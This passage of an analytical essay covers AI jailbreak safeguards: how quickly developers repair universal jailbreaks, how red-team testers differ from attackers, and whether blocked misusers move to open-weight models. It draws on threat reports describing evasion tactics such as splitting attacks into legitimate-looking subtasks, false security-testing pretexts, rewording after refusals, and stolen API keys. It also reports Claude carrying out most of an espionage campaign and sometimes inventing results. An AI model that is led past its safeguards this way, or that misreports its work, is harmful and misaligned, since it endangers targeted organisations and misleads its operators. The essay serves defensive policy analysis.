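If shared methods work for 180 days a year, doubling the delay that the safeguard causes attackers, from 20 to 40 days, reduces the average share only from 47 to 41 per cent. Keeping the delay at 20 days but repairing flaws sooner, so that shared methods work for 30 days a year, reduces it to 19 per cent. Doubling the delay helps much more when nobody shares a method, cutting the share from 14 to 2 per cent. A developer who looked only at the test before release would see that benefit but miss the larger one from faster repair.

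The example leaves out newcomers who hear about the shared method and try it. It also leaves out the possibility that the developer fixes the gap before people finish using the method. If the method takes two days to use and the developer fixes the gap one day after it is shared, nobody who started after the sharing will have succeeded with it.

### How quickly developers must make repairs

The developer described by Clymer and colleagues has three policies. It tests the safeguards before release and does not release the assistant if the estimated risk is above the limit. It keeps testing after release, while watching for jailbreaks that other people publish or sell. If an evaluation predicts that the risk will exceed the limit, the developer has a month to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

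To check whether a month is short enough, the researchers simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly makes every safeguard useless. Novices in the simulation start their attempts at random times, and those who have already started when the jailbreak appears keep their progress. With the example's inputs, the yearly risk takes three months to rise above the limit, because a novice needs time to carry out an attack even with full access to the assistant. A developer who responds within one month would therefore act in time.

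The three-month figure depends on the kind of attack. If a few answers were enough to cause serious harm within days, a month would be far too long. Clymer and colleagues leave such cases as an open problem. The simulation also assumes that news of the jailbreak does not lead more people to attempt an attack. If it did, the risk would reach the limit sooner.

A developer can fix a jailbreak quickly only if it knows about it. The hypothetical developer pays people who report jailbreaks, buys them on black markets if a novice could afford them, and updates its safeguards every 24 hours. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that, in practice, companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, but researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell them.

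Government testers can work more directly with companies. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes rapid exchanges with American and British testers to resolve the flaws they find. Davies told the New York Times that companies try to fix the problems his team reports and then respond to the team (republished in The Indian Express as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*).

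Developers who receive many reports also have to decide which flaws to fix first. Business Standard's *Explained* reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, has published a first common method for rating the severity of jailbreaks of cybersecurity safeguards.

Repairing a safeguard can be disruptive, as it was for Claude Fable 5. CybersecAsia reports that after Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak, the US Commerce Department imposed export controls that led to a temporary worldwide shutdown of the model. Anthropic brought it back with an updated filter, which it said blocked that jailbreak more than 99 per cent of the time. This block rate is good evidence that the repair worked against the known technique, but it does not measure how long an attacker would need to find a variation that works.

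### Whether testers resemble attackers

The people who test safeguards are usually paid specialists, not terrorists or criminals. Clymer and colleagues argue that testers don't have to resemble novice attackers, as long as they are at least as good at evading safeguards. The developer they describe would hire contractors for their skill, pay them bonuses for success and replace those who did much worse than the rest. The contractors would own no shares in the company, since shareholders might prefer a test that allowed the release. They would also have at least the resources of a novice attacker, including money, access to black markets and information about the safeguards.

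Some features of the test make the testers' task easier than an attacker's. Testers can start with the easiest requests, while a real attacker needs particular answers in a particular order. Testers also find out how good each answer is, while a novice attacker may be unable to tell a correct answer from a wrong one and could lose weeks by acting on a mistake. A developer could imitate this by penalising testers for submitting wrong answers. Clymer and colleagues more cautiously let testers submit answers without a penalty. Both options assume that testers do not already know the right answers, which may not be true of people who repeat the exercise.

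A test can also accidentally give testers an unrealistic advantage. A tester who finds a universal jailbreak could use it on every listed request in one afternoon, before the developer's daily update, but a novice attacker might not need more than three answers a day. The developer in the example therefore updates the safeguards during the test after every three successes or every 24 hours, whichever comes first.

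Other differences make real attackers more dangerous than the test suggests. Real attackers can break the law and work for months, and there may be far more of them. If the specialists leave out a route to harm when they write the requests, nobody will test the safeguards against it. Opening a continuing test to the public and paying for success brings in more testers, with more varied approaches. But the test still can't include people who are willing to commit crimes, so the developer has to rely on experts' judgement to account for them.

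The argument also does not apply to a well-funded criminal group or an intelligence service, which might employ people as skilled as the testers. The time the testers took may be a realistic estimate for these attackers, or too high, rather than a cautious lower limit.

Adding a margin for each of these uncertainties would also make the tests more cautious, and Clymer and colleagues worry that overly cautious tests may "cry wolf" and burden companies unnecessarily. But if the developer wrongly assumes that novices are much slower than experts, it will underestimate the risk.

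This assumption greatly affects the result for the invented population with a mean patience of 10 days. The institute's experts took six hours to break GPT-5.5's safeguards, or three-quarters of an eight-hour working day. If novices were as fast, 93 per cent of the population would be patient enough to succeed, compared with 47 per cent if novices took ten times as long. A developer could estimate how much longer novices take by having novices and experts try to break the same safeguard. But if an expert published a method that anyone could copy, it would hardly matter whether novices could find one themselves.

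## Where misusers go when one AI model is guarded

Someone who can't get past one AI model's safeguards may not need that model. They have six main options:

- give up
- keep rewording their requests
- open another account, or use somebody else's
- switch to another company's model
- run an open-weight model
- work without AI

A developer who counts every blocked user as an attack prevented assumes that all blocked users give up. Research on crime and terrorism suggests that some do, but fewer will if they have a close substitute.

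### Harm stopped and harm moved

The net effect of a safeguard is the harm it stops minus the harm that moves elsewhere. Suppose an attacker succeeds 10 per cent of the time with an unguarded leading model, 4 per cent with the best open-weight model and 2 per cent without AI. A perfect safeguard on the leading model lowers the attacker's chance of success by 6 percentage points, to 4 per cent rather than 2, because the attacker can switch to the open-weight model. If the success rate with the open-weight model rises to 8 per cent, the same safeguard lowers the attacker's chance by only 2 points, even though it is as hard to break as before.

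Blocked users will make different choices. Suppose 1,000 people a year would have used the leading model for an attack and succeeded 100 times. The developer then adds an imperfect safeguard.

| What people do after the safeguard | People | Chance of success | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get past it, or return under a new account | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| Use another company's unguarded model | 100 | 10% | 10 |
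| Run the open-weight model | 300 | 4% | 12 |
| Work without AI | 200 | 2% | 4 |
| Give up | 300 | – | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 36 |

The safeguard keeps 900 people off the leading model, where they would have succeeded 90 times. They succeed 26 times by other means, so the safeguard prevents a net 64 successes.

If the open-weight model improves to 8 per cent, an analyst who leaves the number of people in each row unchanged will calculate a net effect of 52. But people who were working without AI now have a reason to switch to the open-weight model, and if they do, the net effect falls to 40. If those who gave up also come back to use it, the net effect falls to 16. Assuming fixed shares causes the same kind of error as assuming fixed attack probabilities.

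The benefit of one company's safeguard also depends on what other companies do. Suppose two companies offer equally capable models, each of which gives attackers a 10 per cent chance of success. If only one company guards its model, attackers can switch to the other and keep their 10 per cent chance. If both guard their models, the chance falls to 4 per cent. Each company could correctly calculate that its safeguard would achieve nothing while the other's model was unguarded, much as an airline may see little point in inspecting bags if other airlines don't.

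### How far open-weight models lag

Most leading AI models are *closed*, so the developer keeps the parameters private and people can use the model only through a controlled service. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many test results into a single index of capability. In May 2026, it found that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones on this index by an average of four months since January. In October 2025, it had put the average lag at three months.

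For hacking, the AI Security Institute (AISI) published its own comparison in July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI tested the models on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and on longer simulated attacks on computer networks. One simulated attack, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, matched closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks. In the simulated attack, it got as far as a closed model from almost seven months earlier. Another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, was five months behind on the short tasks. AISI put the two models' lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. That range slightly understates the lag of DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did worse in the simulated attack than a closed model that was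 seven months older and not among the best at hacking.

AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then tested Kimi K3, whose developer was about to publish its parameters. According to CAISI (2026), Kimi K3 reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. Kimi K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts. It was also given 41 tests of exploiting flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser. The most serious outcome in these tests is running arbitrary code, which Kimi K3 never did and the most capable models did in 20 of the 41 on average.

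In the latest measurement, from October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model on its index of hacking ability, six to seven months behind closed models. This doesn't necessarily mean the gap has widened since July, because Epoch AI and AISI used different tests.

The measured gap between open-weight and closed models depends on the tests used. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public and private tests and argues that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It adds that private tests may exaggerate the gap if an outside company runs the open-weight models badly. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, suggests that open-weight models can look strong but lack some of the general ability of closed ones, which would explain why they did worse in AISI's long attacks. Clark co-founded Anthropic,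 which sells closed models. AISI treated the long attacks as weaker evidence because it had only a few of them.

A lag in months also doesn't measure how much less an attacker can do with an open-weight model than with a closed one. AISI saw some of its largest jumps in hacking ability in two closed models it tested in April 2026, and warned that its results do not predict whether open-weight models will match them. If closed models improve suddenly, guarding them prevents more harm even if the lag stays at four months.

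Price, however, gives attackers a reason to switch away from closed models. AISI estimated that a full-length attempt at a simulated attack cost about $85 with either of two closed models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore run DeepSeek V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one attempt with a closed model. The extra attempts help only with attacks that the weaker model sometimes completes.

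Safeguards also change which model is most useful to an attacker. CAISI turned off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public versions have them on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. An attacker may therefore get more help from Kimi K3 than from a stronger closed model that refuses them.

### What a few months are worth

A safeguard on a leading model can still reduce successful misuse in the meantime, even if open-weight models will catch up in four months. In the same example, attackers make about 333 attempts in four months and would succeed 33 times if the leading model were unguarded. If they use the open-weight model instead, and their success rate rises steadily from 4 to 10 per cent over that period, they succeed about 23 times.

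Attackers could also wait until the open-weight model catches up. If they all do, and defenders do nothing in the meantime, the same 33 successes happen a few months later. If defenders use that time to fix enough flaws to halve the attackers' chance of success, about 17 happen. The leading model will also have improved by then, so a developer who guards each new model can keep attackers several months behind for as long as open-weight models lag.

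This time is most useful to defenders who can use the best closed models to find flaws and can fix them quickly. Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous capabilities openly, points out that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week but a hospital cannot (*Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, The Next Web).

A security fix protects users only after they receive it. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but had not yet sent them to users, so attackers could learn about the flaws while users were still exposed.

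### What misusers did

AI companies publish threat reports about people they catch misusing their models. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group, which the company calls GTG-1002 and believes was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a few of them.

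The group's operators told Anthropic's model, Claude, that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Their software divided each attack into small tasks that looked legitimate on their own. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. The company detected the campaign in September 2025 and then spent ten days investigating, banning accounts as it found them and notifying affected organisations.

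Anthropic doesn't say what the group did after the bans. The group could still use the open-source hacking tools it mainly relied on, and it had apparently already passed some of its access to other teams. It might also have been able to connect its software to another AI model. A weaker model would probably have made the work harder, since even Claude sometimes invented results that the operators had to check.

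Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers many more cases, from December 2025 to August 2026. The misusers included suspected state spies, criminals, spyware companies and political activists. Several reworded their requests after a refusal. A Russian-speaking propagandist in the Central African Republic asked Claude to help him name real people as militants. When Claude refused, he attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead.

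Others used multiple accounts, hid their location or used somebody else's access. One person in Bangladesh used 29 accounts to produce fake news. Iranian propagandists used foreign phone numbers and software that hid their location, because Anthropic blocks access from Iran. An activist who attacked European political organisations worked for a month using only stolen API keys, which are codes that let software use an AI service at the key owner's expense. Criminals linked to a group called ShinyHunters used a victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

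There is less evidence of people moving from one company's models to another's. OpenAI told Anthropic about repeat offenders on its platform, which led Anthropic to a Claude account producing fake grassroots posts about Kenyan politics. The operator may have turned to Claude because OpenAI had banned him, or he may have been using both all along.

A misuser who uses several AI tools has not necessarily been displaced by safeguards. The Bangladeshi operator asked Claude to write descriptions of images, and Anthropic thinks he probably gave them to other AI models because Claude could not make images. He would have needed another model even if Claude had had no safeguards.

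### Why threat reports undercount

A company sees only the people who use its own models, and it reports only some of those it catches. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, but it included only those it knew enough about to study in detail. It chooses cases for its threat reports because they are notable or new, so the reports can't show how common each type of misuse is.

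When an AI company counts the banned users who continue their misuse, it is especially likely to miss those who moved elsewhere. No company can monitor someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer, and requests made with a stolen key look like those of the key's owner. Suppose a company bans 100 people and later finds 20 of them using new accounts. The other 80 may have given up, moved to another model or opened accounts that the company hasn't noticed. The share who continued could therefore be anywhere from 20 to 100 per cent. Crime researchers can look for displaced burglaries in neighbouring streets, but an AI company can't observe its competitors' users in the same way.

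In the period covered by the 2026 report, Anthropic found malicious hacking on its other models but none on Claude Fable and Mythos. Strong safeguards may have stopped attackers or sent them to the other models, but attackers may also have had less access to Fable and Mythos, or Anthropic may have failed to notice them.

### Whether guarding closed models is worth the cost

Sceptics argue that safeguards on closed models inconvenience honest users while attackers simply switch to open-weight ones. Whether they are right depends on how much less likely attackers are to succeed with an open-weight model. In the example with a perfect safeguard, suppose there are 1,000 attempts a year and each success costs the victim €100,000. The safeguard prevents €6 million of losses a year if the open-weight model gives a 4 per cent chance of success, but only €2 million if it gives 8 per cent. A safeguard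 that costs €3 million a year, including the cost of refusing legitimate requests, is worth having if the open-weight model gives less than a 7 per cent chance.

Once open-weight models have caught up with an older closed model, blocking requests to it achieves little, which is a reason to put the strictest safeguards on the newest models. Monitoring older models may still be useful, because a company that sees an attack being run on its own service can warn the victims, as Anthropic did with GTG-1002. It can't do that if a refusal sends the attacker to an open-weight model instead.

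Criminals' behaviour suggests that closed models still offer them something that open-weight models don't. They steal and sell access to Claude even though anyone can download an open-weight model. One Russian-speaking criminal tried more than a dozen ways to reach a version of Claude that Anthropic had not yet released, and failed. But a stolen access key also provides free computing power and hides the user's identity, so the trade in keys doesn't show how much of a key's value comes from the model's greater ability.

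Supporters of open-weight models point out that these models help defenders too. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more, but Papadatos considers this claim overstated. AISI lists other benefits, such as keeping data private and allowing some safety research, but warns that a developer cannot withdraw an open-weight model once people have copies.

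People also disagree about what a new open-weight model should be compared with. Its developer may argue that it adds little risk because attackers already have a model almost as good. This can be true of each release even when the releases together add substantial risk. If four successive models each raise attackers' chance of success by one percentage point, from 4 to 8 per cent overall, together they double the number of successful attacks.

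Comparing each model with a world without AI would show the whole increase in risk, but it would exaggerate how much one developer could reduce that risk by holding back a model when an equally good one was already available. A single developer's decision should therefore be judged against the best existing alternative. A rule that applies to every developer should be judged against what attackers could use if all developers followed it.

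### What shared records could settle

Companies could measure some displacement by comparing records. Suppose one company bans 500 people and shares identifying information about them with a second. The second company finds that 20 of them opened accounts in the month before the ban and 60 in the month after. The difference of 40 suggests that the ban led 8 per cent of the 500 to switch, provided nothing else changed in that month. The true figure is probably higher, because the second company will not recognise everyone.

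Two companies could also use the overlap between their lists to estimate how many misusers neither has caught. Biologists count animals in a similar way, by marking those they catch and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. If the companies catch n₁ and n₂ people, and m of them are on both lists, then:

Estimated total = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

With 200 people on one list, 150 on the other and 30 on both, the estimate is 1,000 misusers, of whom the companies have caught 320. The formula assumes that every misuser uses both services and that each company catches people independently. The estimate is too low if one company tips off the other, because the overlap grows, and too high if many people use only one of the services, because the overlap shrinks.

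These comparisons would show how many people move between companies, and so how much the companies would gain by strengthening their safeguards together. They would not show how many people switch to an open-weight model on their own computers. Evidence of that would have to come from other sources, such as computers that police seize after an attack.
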